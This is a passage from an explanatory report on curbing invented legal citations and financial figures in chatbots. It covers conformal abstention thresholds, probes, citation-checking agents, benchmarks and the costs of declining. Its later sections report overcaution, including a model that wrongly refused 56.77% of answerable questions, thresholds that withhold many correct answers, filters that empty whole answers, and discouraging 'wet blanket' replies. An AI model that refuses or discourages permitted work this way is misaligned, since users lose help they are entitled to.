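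Wang proposes using the scores to decide which answers a person should review. For Qwen3-8B on FinQA, reviewing the 20% of answers that the probe rated lowest would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 37% for self-rating. If the system withheld those answers instead, the error rate among the rest would fall from 30% to about 21%. This improvement is useful for an analyst who has a reviewer, but the remaining error rate is far too high for figures that nobody will check.

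### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Confidence scores may not be calibrated, so a threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee that 90% of the answers above it are right. Conformal methods solve this by choosing the threshold from test results. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives a version that limits the error rate among the answers given.

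The developer collects a calibration set of questions that have known answers and were not used in training. The model answers the questions, the estimator gives each answer a confidence score, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the answers that pass and the errors among them, then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The developer chooses the most lenient threshold that keeps this upper estimate within the limit.

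Suppose the limit is 5% and 400 answers pass a threshold, 12 of them wrong. The measured error rate is 3%, but another 400 questions could have gone worse. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact calculation for counts like these, puts the true rate below about 4.8% with 95% confidence, so the threshold qualifies. With 16 errors the bound would be about 6%, and the developer would need a stricter threshold. A simpler bound, named after Hoeffding, is

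measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of answers that pass and δ is the accepted chance of failure, here 5%. It gives 9.1% for 12 errors out of 400, so it would reject a threshold that the exact method accepts.

With the exact bound on TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 94% of questions under a 10% error limit, with a measured error rate of 9.0%. Under a 5% limit it answered 72%, with an error rate of 4.2%. The smaller Qwen2.5 3B answered 52% under the 10% limit. Under the 5% limit, no threshold qualified in 34 of 100 random splits of the data, and in the other splits the model answered 24% of questions on average. When no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the limit is unattainable, which is more useful to a law firm than a threshold that exceeds the limit without warning.

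The proof requires the developer to divide δ among all the thresholds tried. Dong and Shinnou didn't do this in their experiments, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results, although the measured rates mostly stayed within the limits. The guarantee also depends on the grader. Theirs accepted a TriviaQA answer if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so a citation with one wrong digit would probably pass.

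Some conformal methods give a weaker guarantee. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) limits wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, including those the model declines. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets four wrong meets a 5% limit of this kind, although a fifth of its answers are wrong. A lawyer who reads "5% error rate" will probably assume that at most 5% of the answers given are wrong.

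All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration set closely enough that swapping old and new questions wouldn't change the statistics, a property called exchangeability. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the mix of questions changes. The researchers set one threshold on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% limit, then raised the share of hard questions to half. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 32%, up from 11% and 9% when the mix stayed the same.

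Changing the prompt did more damage. When Salem and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold brought the error rate down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. The developer of a legal chatbot would therefore have to recalibrate the threshold after changing the system prompt or the model. Calibrating on famous appeals would also do little to protect users who mostly ask about obscure trial-court orders.

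### A stricter threshold for law and finance

A single threshold for all subjects can meet its limit on average while legal answers do much worse. To prevent this, a developer could calibrate each subject separately, using legal questions with checked citations, financial questions with checked figures and a sample of everything else, with limits of, say, 1%, 1% and 10%. In the experiment with more hard questions, no trials exceeded the limit for either Qwen or Llama when each difficulty level had its own threshold. Those levels came from each model's own confidence, which may have made the result look better than it should. When the levels were based on another model's scores, 2% of trials exceeded the limit, compared with 31% for Qwen and 36% for Llama under a single threshold.

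Strict error limits require many checked answers. Even if no answer that passes the threshold is wrong, 95% confidence requires 29 passing answers for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. A limit of 0.3%, about what a brief with 20 citations needs, requires 998. If only a third of the calibration questions pass, someone has to check about 3,000 answers to meet that 0.3% limit. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a new set of questions under a 10% limit, 25 labelled examples from that set were too few to certify any threshold. With 50 examples, Llama answered 28% of questions, and with 500 it answered 70%.

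Guaranteeing every group at once reduces coverage further. Salem and colleagues' full method, which divides δ among the groups and tries the most specific threshold first, cut coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Grading mistakes in the calibration set also reduce coverage. With a single threshold for Qwen, randomly reversing 5% of the right-or-wrong labels lowered coverage from 85% to 57%, and reversing 10% lowered it to 9%. The system became too cautious rather than unsafe, but a legal database that failed to recognize alternative references for the same decision could make the system nearly useless.

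A developer can also set the threshold according to how serious each kind of error is, as Demir (2026) did in *Commit or Abstain?* with a legal test. Each of the 5,314 questions shows a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and the model has to choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

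Demir then checked the best of the six, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a cheap decision model, which returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Accepting Gemini's choice only when the decision model agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person had to check the question even though the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

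In another version, the system withheld an answer when the decision model's probability for "none of these" passed a threshold. Demir chose thresholds for several ratios of how bad a wrong citation is compared with an unnecessary review. When a wrong citation counted as ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. The ratios are illustrative, since Demir knew of no measurement of the real one. The test covers real cases cited for the wrong point, not invented case names.

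Separate thresholds also require a classifier that recognizes legal and financial questions. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers with legal citations. The classifier correctly labels 950 of the questions (95%) as legal, and 1% of the answers to them are wrong. It labels the other 50 as general, so their answers face a looser threshold, and 20% are wrong. The total is 9.5 + 10, or 19.5 wrong answers, almost twice the limit of 10. Mislabeling a general question as legal holds its answer to the stricter threshold and causes over-refusals.

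Existing theory only partly solves this problem. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends a related guarantee to groups with fractional membership, which could suit a classifier that rates a question 70% likely to be legal. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) leaves wrong group labels to future research. As a practical safeguard, software could check the draft as well as the question. Case references and currency amounts have recognizable formats, so the software could apply the strict threshold whenever a draft contains one.

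### Answers with many claims

A single score for a whole brief is not much use, because the brief may cite one invented case and 19 real ones. Conformal filtering splits the draft into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. To set that threshold, the developer first finds the lowest threshold for each calibration question at which all the surviving claims are true. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% limit on answers containing false claims, the method uses the 90th lowest of these thresholds. A new answer then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, provided it resembles the calibration answers. For a long answer, this is a much stronger guarantee than a 10% error rate per claim.

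An empty answer contains no false claims, so a filter can meet its accuracy target by deleting everything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filtering on biographies, mathematics and general questions, and gave the models reference texts containing the information they needed. Under strict limits, the filter often deleted so much that little or nothing useful remained. When the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share of fully correct answers fell well below the target. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set could bring the share back to the target, but it left many more answers empty. An invented precedent with a realistic name and reference is a plausible false claim of this kind.

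The threshold can also vary with the prompt. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate from the prompt how strict the filter needs to be, then corrects the estimate on a second calibration set. This could, in principle, tighten the filter for legal prompts without a separate classifier.

Probes can score a long answer as the model writes it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to mark invented names, dates and citations, partly on prompts that asked about landmark court cases or requested references. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, their best probe scored 0.90 on the ranking measure that Wang used, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy.

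Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training data by searching the web for each item, and its labels matched a human checker's on 84% of a sample of 50. In a separate test with planted errors, it found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Obeso and colleagues counted an item as invented if the search found too little information to decide. This does little harm for landmark cases, but a developer who labelled obscure trial-court orders the same way could train the probe to reject real ones.

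## Checking citations and figures against records

Software can check a citation or a filed figure against the record, whereas a confidence score only estimates whether it is right. For example, software can look up whether a case with the stated name starts at page 348 of a given volume, or find a company's reported debt in a filing. A lookup also works when the model is confidently wrong, while repeated sampling fails in that situation. Most claims in a legal or financial document can't be looked up, such as whether a court would excuse a late filing, which is a matter of judgment.

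### One citation and one figure, step by step

Liu and colleagues give a typical example of a false citation, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". Software first extracts the case name, volume, reporter (the series of books), first page, specific pages cited, court and year. It then searches a database for the case that starts at 995 F.2d 348, which is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The name and the reference don't match, so the software should remove the citation or have the model search for the intended case.

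If the names had matched, the software would fetch the opinion, compare any quotation word for word, and check whether pages 352–53 support the point. It could show a citation that passed every check and flag one whose page it couldn't read. If the database had returned nothing, the software should flag the citation and search again, because databases have gaps.

For a figure, the software extracts the company, the accounting item, the period, the amount and the unit. Large American companies tag their accounts in a machine-readable format called XBRL, which records most of these details for each number. In a test described in *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave $7,832 million as Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year, as of the end of fiscal 2026. That number appears in Microsoft's first-quarter report, but the year-end figure was $9,227 million.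 Software that only searched the filings for "7,832" would have approved the answer. Checking the period as well would have caught the error and could have supplied the right number.

### How well AI agents catch false citations

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short excerpts to measure how well AI systems check citations. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements of case holdings that they had checked by hand. The excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have one of the five kinds of error found in real filings.

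The test used 390 of the excerpts and ran five models as agents, so each model could choose its next action, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web or reading part of an opinion. Each agent kept a running record of which items it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled, and could take at most 30 steps per excerpt.

GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% when it had no tools. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were really false, so about six in ten flags were false alarms. The F1 score combines the two rates:

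F1 = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, showed the opposite pattern when it ran the newer model Opus 4.8. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 68.8%.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because false citations make up about a quarter of the benchmark but a far smaller share of most real briefs. The published rates imply that GPT-5 raised roughly 0.4 false alarms for every sound citation, and Claude Code about 0.06. In a brief with 19 sound citations and one false one, GPT-5 would raise seven or eight false alarms and have an 84% chance of catching the error. Claude Code would raise about one and have a 63% chance. A law clerk could tolerate seven false alarms in one brief, but a chatbot that deleted every flagged citation would lose more than a third of the sound ones.

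The errors that agents missed were mostly of the kinds that require reading the opinion:

| Share of errors found | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Real case, unsupported point | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

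The perfect scores in the top row slightly overstate how well models detect invented citations. Liu and colleagues made up citations to reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a model could spot some of them without a lookup. Chatbots usually invent cases in real reporters, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*. The misquotation scores could be higher. The planted misquotations change one or two words, and ordinary text comparison against the opinion would find them all, apart from some trouble with brackets and ellipses.

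Agents are also slow. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, or more than four per citation, so a brief with 20 citations would take nearly 90 steps. It ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. Among the missed errors that Liu and colleagues examined, the step limit caused 36.7%, and lapses such as stopping early or answering in the wrong format caused another 30.6%. GPT-5 also wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup in about 40% of excerpts. A fixed program could look up every citation first, so that the agent would only have to read the results.

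### Real cases that do not support the point

The low scores for wrong pages have two possible causes. Free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers, and models may be bad at judging whether a page supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) removed the first cause by giving each model the text of the cited page. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Some were left unchanged, and others were changed to point to a different case or a different page of the same case.

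The fourteen model setups caught 93–100% of citations to unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The usual mistake was to accept a page because it discussed the right topic, so better access to page numbers would help but wouldn't solve the problem.

Stricter models raised more false alarms here too, though the trade-off varied by model. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but also flagged 34.9% of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and flagged only 4.1% of the sound citations. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning balanced the two better, catching 59.8% and wrongly flagging 13.1%. Telling the models to check the specific page raised the share caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also increased false alarms. Some of the "wrong" pages may actually support the point they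 were cited for, since three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time.

Models do much better when asked whether an opinion supports a claim anywhere in its text. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 short claims built from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The claims are written like the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A quarter of the claims are supported by the decision, half contradict it, and a quarter add something it doesn't mention. Seven models each read the full decision and sorted the claims into these three groups.

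The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 97% right, though it also helped to build the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage. All but one of the seven models got at least 90%. Overall, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it didn't mention. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 49% of the unmentioned claims. The hardest claims mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cites, and the models judged only 72% of those correctly on average. This weakness matters for chatbots because an invented holding is more likely to add something to a case than to contradict it.

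Some errors arise because the models use legal knowledge that isn't in the record. One claim described an appeal as being about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the number of the statute, which does cover that offence, and most models accepted the claim. Demir and Canbaz count accepting it as an error because the words aren't in the decision. A practising lawyer might well disagree, so a few of the measured errors are open to argument. All seven models were wrong about the same claim in only eight cases, which suggests that a system could send a claim to a person whenever two or three models disagree about it.

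Even a case that the brief describes accurately can be useless, because a later court may have overruled it or it may come from a jurisdiction whose rulings don't bind the judge. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for testing for both problems, along with the date, the court and the stage of the case. CourtListener doesn't record whether a decision is still good law, so a check that relies on it alone would pass an overruled case.

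### Right number, wrong account

NumTrace applies the same idea to finance. It has 540 questions about 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The questions cover company accounts, executives' deferred pay and investment managers' quarterly reports of their shareholdings. For each number in an answer, the scoring software checks whether the digits match the cited source, whether the number refers to what the answer claims, and whether the source is authoritative and supports the claim.

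One question asks how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group, and the group held 2,854,645 shares. Zhu and colleagues call this a "right number, wrong account" error. (They also use the label for correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs.) The table gives the results for the three agents tested:

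| Agent | Digits match the source | Right number, wrong account | The same, shareholding reports only | Items declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% | 18.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% | 34.3% | 3.3% |

These models almost never miscopied a number, so nearly everything would pass a check that only looks for the digits in the source. In 68% to 82% of the faulty claims, the number was right but attached to the wrong thing. Questions about a whole group's holdings were the hardest, with fewer than half of the numbers in the answers referring to the right thing, though these questions covered only nine groups.

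DeepSeek has a higher error rate, but it also declines to answer much less often, so the table doesn't establish that it reads filings less well. The agents could find documents only through a simple keyword search, which returned all the necessary passages for just 57% of the questions in a trial with standard queries. An agent that could browse freely would probably do better.

The scoring software also made mistakes. A financial analyst reviewed a sample of its verdicts and found that about 20% of the "wrong account" verdicts and about 5% of the passes were mistaken. An earlier version had passed only 70.8% of Claude's claims on meaning. After Zhu and colleagues fixed its bugs, the software passed 93.8% of the same claims.

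One proposal is to use the check to block any number until tags and filing rules confirm what it refers to. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would have to work without the reference answers that the benchmark relies on.

### Finding errors inside a set of accounts

Accounts can also be checked without an outside record, because many of the numbers must agree with each other. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and net income must be the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement. For *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) changed one number in some of the accounts of 43 large American companies, by between 0.5% and more than 20%, and asked models whether the accounts were consistent. The main comparison used 43 unchanged sets of accounts and 62 with an error.

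Nine of the fourteen models flagged 95–100% of the clean accounts. They included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which caught every error by flagging everything. The older Claude Sonnet 4 caught every error and raised no false alarms, but the test had only 43 clean sets of accounts, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

Most of GPT-4.1's false alarms came from correct arithmetic on incomplete data. For example, it added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then objected that this didn't match the reported current assets of $35.0 billion. The accounts it saw omitted Cisco's other current assets. The prompt probably encouraged this by listing simplified sums for the models to check, so these rates may reflect the prompt more than the models.

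Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly an artefact of how the errors were planted. Some stood out because they had decimals, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the planted numbers, the model found 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms.

A plain program with 15 fixed rules found 52% of the errors in the same accounts and raised no false alarms. With twice as many rules, it found every error but also flagged every clean set, because the added rules assumed that the visible lines were complete. For a chatbot that quotes a company's accounts, the small set of exact rules seems the better first filter.

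### Legal research tools that search before they answer

Commercial legal research tools combine a model with a large legal database, so they should be more accurate than a general chatbot. The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% that UNC Law Library cites come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, who tested the main American products in 2024. The products did better than GPT-4 on its own, but much worse than the vendors had promised. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of an early version of the study, puts Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI at just over 17% and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research at over 34%.

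These figures are now out of date. LexisNexis introduced a successor, Protégé, in January 2025, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that the company now promises to reduce hallucinations, not to eliminate them. One lawyer who had relied on the earlier assurance was fined $3,500. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, now sells an assistant called CoCounsel, which also makes errors. *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (Berman, 2026) reports that in *U.S. v. Farris*, in April 2026, a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, though one case can't show how often such mistakes occur.

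No independent retest of the current Lexis and Westlaw products seems to exist. The testing company Vals AI published a study of 200 American legal research questions in October 2025, but Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that it left out the market leaders. LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the study covered Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, and found them at least as accurate as human lawyers. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an August 2026 evaluation in which Thomson Reuters had experienced attorneys review CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, and the tasks came from the company's own benchmark.

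The closest thing to a 2026 retest is *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which covers systems that researchers built themselves. It tested eight combinations of a search method and a model on questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material didn't support. The best combination, which used GPT-5, made unsupported claims in 8% of its civil code answers and 20% of its data protection answers. The data protection answers contained about 18 claims each, and only 1.5% of those claims were unsupported, so the longer answers explain much of the gap between the two laws.

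The exact rates deserve some caution. For GPT-5 on the civil code, a stricter count of only the claims that contradict the reference is 17% of answers, twice the full count, even though the full count should include those claims. The models are also not the latest. Still, the study gives no reason to think adding a search is enough by itself.

### Paywalls, unpublished decisions and restated accounts

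The reliability of a citation check depends on the records it uses, and American court records are scattered. The federal courts' own system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. CourtListener is free, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free checking tools from the non-profit that runs it. But when Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from real briefs, CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of those were decisions cited by a Westlaw or Lexis number, which is often the usual way to cite the many decisions that never appear in a printed reporter.

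Weaker agents treated a missing record as proof that a citation was invented. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 in other ways, for instance by finding another opinion that cited the same case. Separately, about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

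This gap hurts people without lawyers most, because they rely heavily on chatbots and rarely have a Westlaw subscription. No free American database is complete enough to settle whether a case exists, but Canada has one. CanLII covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001, and an Ontario tribunal has remarked that "a simple search on CanLII" is enough to find out whether a case exists.

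Company filings are free, but they change. In reports on shareholdings, one type of amendment replaces the earlier list and another adds to it, so software that doesn't distinguish them will drop shares or count them twice. Values in these reports were in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have been in dollars since, so it is easy to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. When restated accounts leave two official figures for one year, the checker should accept either if the answer names the filing it came from, and prefer the later one if the user doesn't specify which. Most private American companies don't publish accounts, so the model has to rely on its own confidence or decline to answer questions about their figures.

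### Using the checks to train the model

The same lookups can produce labels for training. A developer can ask a model for thousands of references from memory and have software mark each one as confirmed, contradicted or not found. The developer could then use these labels to choose which questions get an "I don't know" in fine-tuning, to set the reward in reinforcement learning, or to train a probe. For checking whether a case exists, a database match should be more reliable than having a language model search the web, as Obeso and colleagues did.

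A developer who used only CourtListener and counted "not found" results as wrong would reject about 10% of genuine citations like those in the briefs, which at λ = 9 is enough to cancel the reward for answering. If these results earned a reward of zero, the same as declining, the model could invent Westlaw numbers without penalty. The developer could instead pay for a fuller database, or train only on questions whose answers are in the free one and separately test how the model handles unpublished decisions.

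Planted errors can also provide labels, since whoever plants an error knows where it is. Liu and colleagues set aside 70% of their excerpts for training, and Panda mentions an earlier project, FISCAL, that trained small checking models on artificial financial claims. But a checker may learn to recognize only the kinds of errors that were planted. If it was trained on non-existent reporters or stray decimals, it could score well in tests and still miss a fabrication like *Varghese*.

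Labels for whether a case supports a point are the least reliable, because another model usually has to supply them. If that model wrongly flags 13% of sound citations, as GPT-5.4 did on court opinions, a high penalty for errors would teach the trained model to stop citing. A developer could attach a low penalty to these labels, or use them only where several models agree, and keep the high penalty for errors it can confirm by lookup.

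## What declining costs in coverage and helpfulness

Most of the safeguards described so far make a chatbot withhold more, so users lose right answers that the model can't distinguish from wrong ones. If the model declines the whole request and not just the doubtful item, users also lose the rest of the help in the reply, such as an explanation of the law. Better confidence estimates reduce the first loss, and developers could avoid most of the second by training the model to withhold only the doubtful item.

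### Two thresholds for 1,000 legal questions

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand people each ask a chatbot for a precedent and an explanation of the rule behind it. The model has a 98% chance of citing a suitable case correctly for each of 500 people, 75% for each of another 300 and 20% for each of the last 200, and it estimates these chances accurately. Its explanations are sound 90% of the time.

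| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations given | 800 | 500 |
| Right | 715 | 490 |
| Wrong | 85 | 10 |
| Error rate among answers | 10.6% | 2% |
| Right citations withheld | 40 | 265 |
| Sound explanations lost if the model declines whole requests | 180 | 450 |

Raising the threshold removes 75 wrong citations and loses 225 right ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. At the higher threshold, more than half of the citations the model withholds are right. A model that perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones would give all 755 right citations and no wrong ones.

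The figures in the last row drop to zero if the model declines only to name the case. Training can also reduce coverage and helpfulness by much more than the threshold implies, since a model can end up declining everything or start refusing related topics.

Over-refusal can be severe in real models. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a factual test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

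### What recent Claude models gain and lose

Anthropic tests its models on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book set of questions on 41 topics. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error penalty λ is 1. Declining counts as zero. The table uses figures from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026). The rates marked "about" and the last column are calculated from the other figures.

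| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 49% | 35.0% | about 16% | 0.14 | 42% |
| Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 0.20 | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 58% | 21.2% | about 21% | 0.37 | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | about 73% | 20.9% | 5.7% | 0.53 | 22% |

Compared with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 gave 8.5 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about two fewer right ones. That is a good tradeoff even for casual use, although Anthropic warns that the second half of Sonnet 5's training run was unhealthy, which may have affected the results. Mythos 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 because of its greater knowledge, giving about as many wrong answers but about 15 more right ones per 100 questions.

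Mythos 5 still often guessed instead of declining. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 79% incorrectly and declined the rest, while Sonnet 5 declined half. This probably explains the rankings that *Behold Mythos!* reports for Fable 5, the public version of the same model. Fable 5 came first on the overall AA-Omniscience index but 15th on a measure of how often a model declines instead of answering incorrectly.

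The next version guessed more. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. (The two cards give different scores for Mythos 5, so their figures can't be combined.)

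A nearly equal net score means that right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount. The two versions therefore tie at λ = 1, but the newer one scores lower at λ = 9, so a law firm relying only on the model's memory should prefer the older version. Anthropic gives a single result for all 41 topics, so the comparison may not hold for case law. The comparison is also one version out of date, because Anthropic has released Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November.

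A reply can also be less helpful without declining the request. Anthropic has one model hold thousands of simulated conversations with each new model, and another model grades them. One grade, "wet blanket", measures an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone. Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 in these conversations, but its wet-blanket score was slightly worse. It refused harmless requests at nearly the same rate. Hallucination here mostly means misrepresenting files and earlier messages, which is closer to the invented testimony in the New Mexico appeal than to an invented precedent.

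Anthropic suggests the discouraging tone may be linked to the model's reduced flattery. Mythos 5.1 has a worse wet-blanket score than Mythos 5 even though it declines fewer factual questions, so a model can become more discouraging without declining more often. A developer who tracks only coverage would miss a model that explains the law correctly but talks a tenant out of contesting an eviction.

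### Theorems on validity and breadth

Some theorists have asked whether a system that avoids false output must also lose some true output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this as a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" in the game is any infinite set of valid strings, such as sentences or docket numbers. Both players know a list of possible languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually including every string. After each one, the generator has to produce a new string. It wins if everything it produces from some point on is valid.

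For many lists of languages, the generator can never identify which one the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point where it produces only valid strings. Their method keeps moving to narrower languages that fit the strings seen so far, until everything it might produce is valid. This reduces breadth, the range of valid strings that the generator can still produce.

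A court might number its cases with every whole number, or with every whole number up to some switching point and only even numbers after that. Suppose a generator is trained on every number up to 1,000 and a few larger even ones. Even numbers are safe because they are valid under either system. But if the court never switched, a generator that sticks to even numbers misses every odd number above 1,000. If it produces those odd numbers too, and the court switched at 1,000, it invents cases. More examples don't remove the doubt, because even if 1,001 turns up, the court may have switched just after it.

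In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) define full breadth as the ability to produce every unseen valid string, with a probability that approaches 1 as the training data grows. They prove that for most lists of languages, a large class of generators can't combine full breadth with validity. The class includes models that predict the next piece of text, as chatbots do.

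Later work treats breadth as a matter of degree. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measures it by density, roughly the share of valid strings that the generator covers. If the court never switched, the generator that sticks to even numbers has a density of about one half. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the generator a set rate of errors and proves that, for every combination of error rate and density, some list of languages permits that combination but no stricter one. It leaves open when a higher error rate would allow more breadth. A developer would want to know, for example, whether tolerating 1% false citations would let a model cite many more obscure cases.

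Unlike a legal chatbot, the generator in this game can't look anything up or decline to answer. It avoids errors by producing a narrower range of output, like a chatbot that cites the same few famous cases whatever the question. The proofs also concern the worst case with unlimited data, not typical error rates.

The theorems also assume that the generator is trained only on valid strings, and this assumption matters most. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for any countable list of languages, a generator can achieve both validity and full breadth if it is also given examples marked as invalid. Post-training can supply such examples, including invented citations that software has identified by checking a legal database. The theorems therefore give a reason to train on marked errors as well as true text, but they don't show that a chatbot has to stop citing obscure precedents to avoid inventing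 citations.

### How people react when a chatbot declines

Nahar and colleagues showed each of 599 American adults 18 general questions with prepared answers, on subjects including health, law and finance. One group saw nine true and nine false answers. In the other groups, the chatbot declined to answer two or four of the questions, either without explanation or with a brief one, such as that it had not found enough relevant information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

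Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. On average, answers scored about 1.9 points higher for satisfaction than refusals. When there were two refusals, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the rise was from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance.

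This affects training too, because developers often reward the replies that people prefer. Nahar and colleagues warn that such rewards could teach a model to guess. These ratings suggest that users would prefer an invented case to "I don't know" even if they suspected it was false.

Participants gave similar overall ratings to systems that declined some questions and systems that declined none. Developers who fear losing customers when a model declines may be overestimating the risk, at least if it declines no more than about a fifth of questions.

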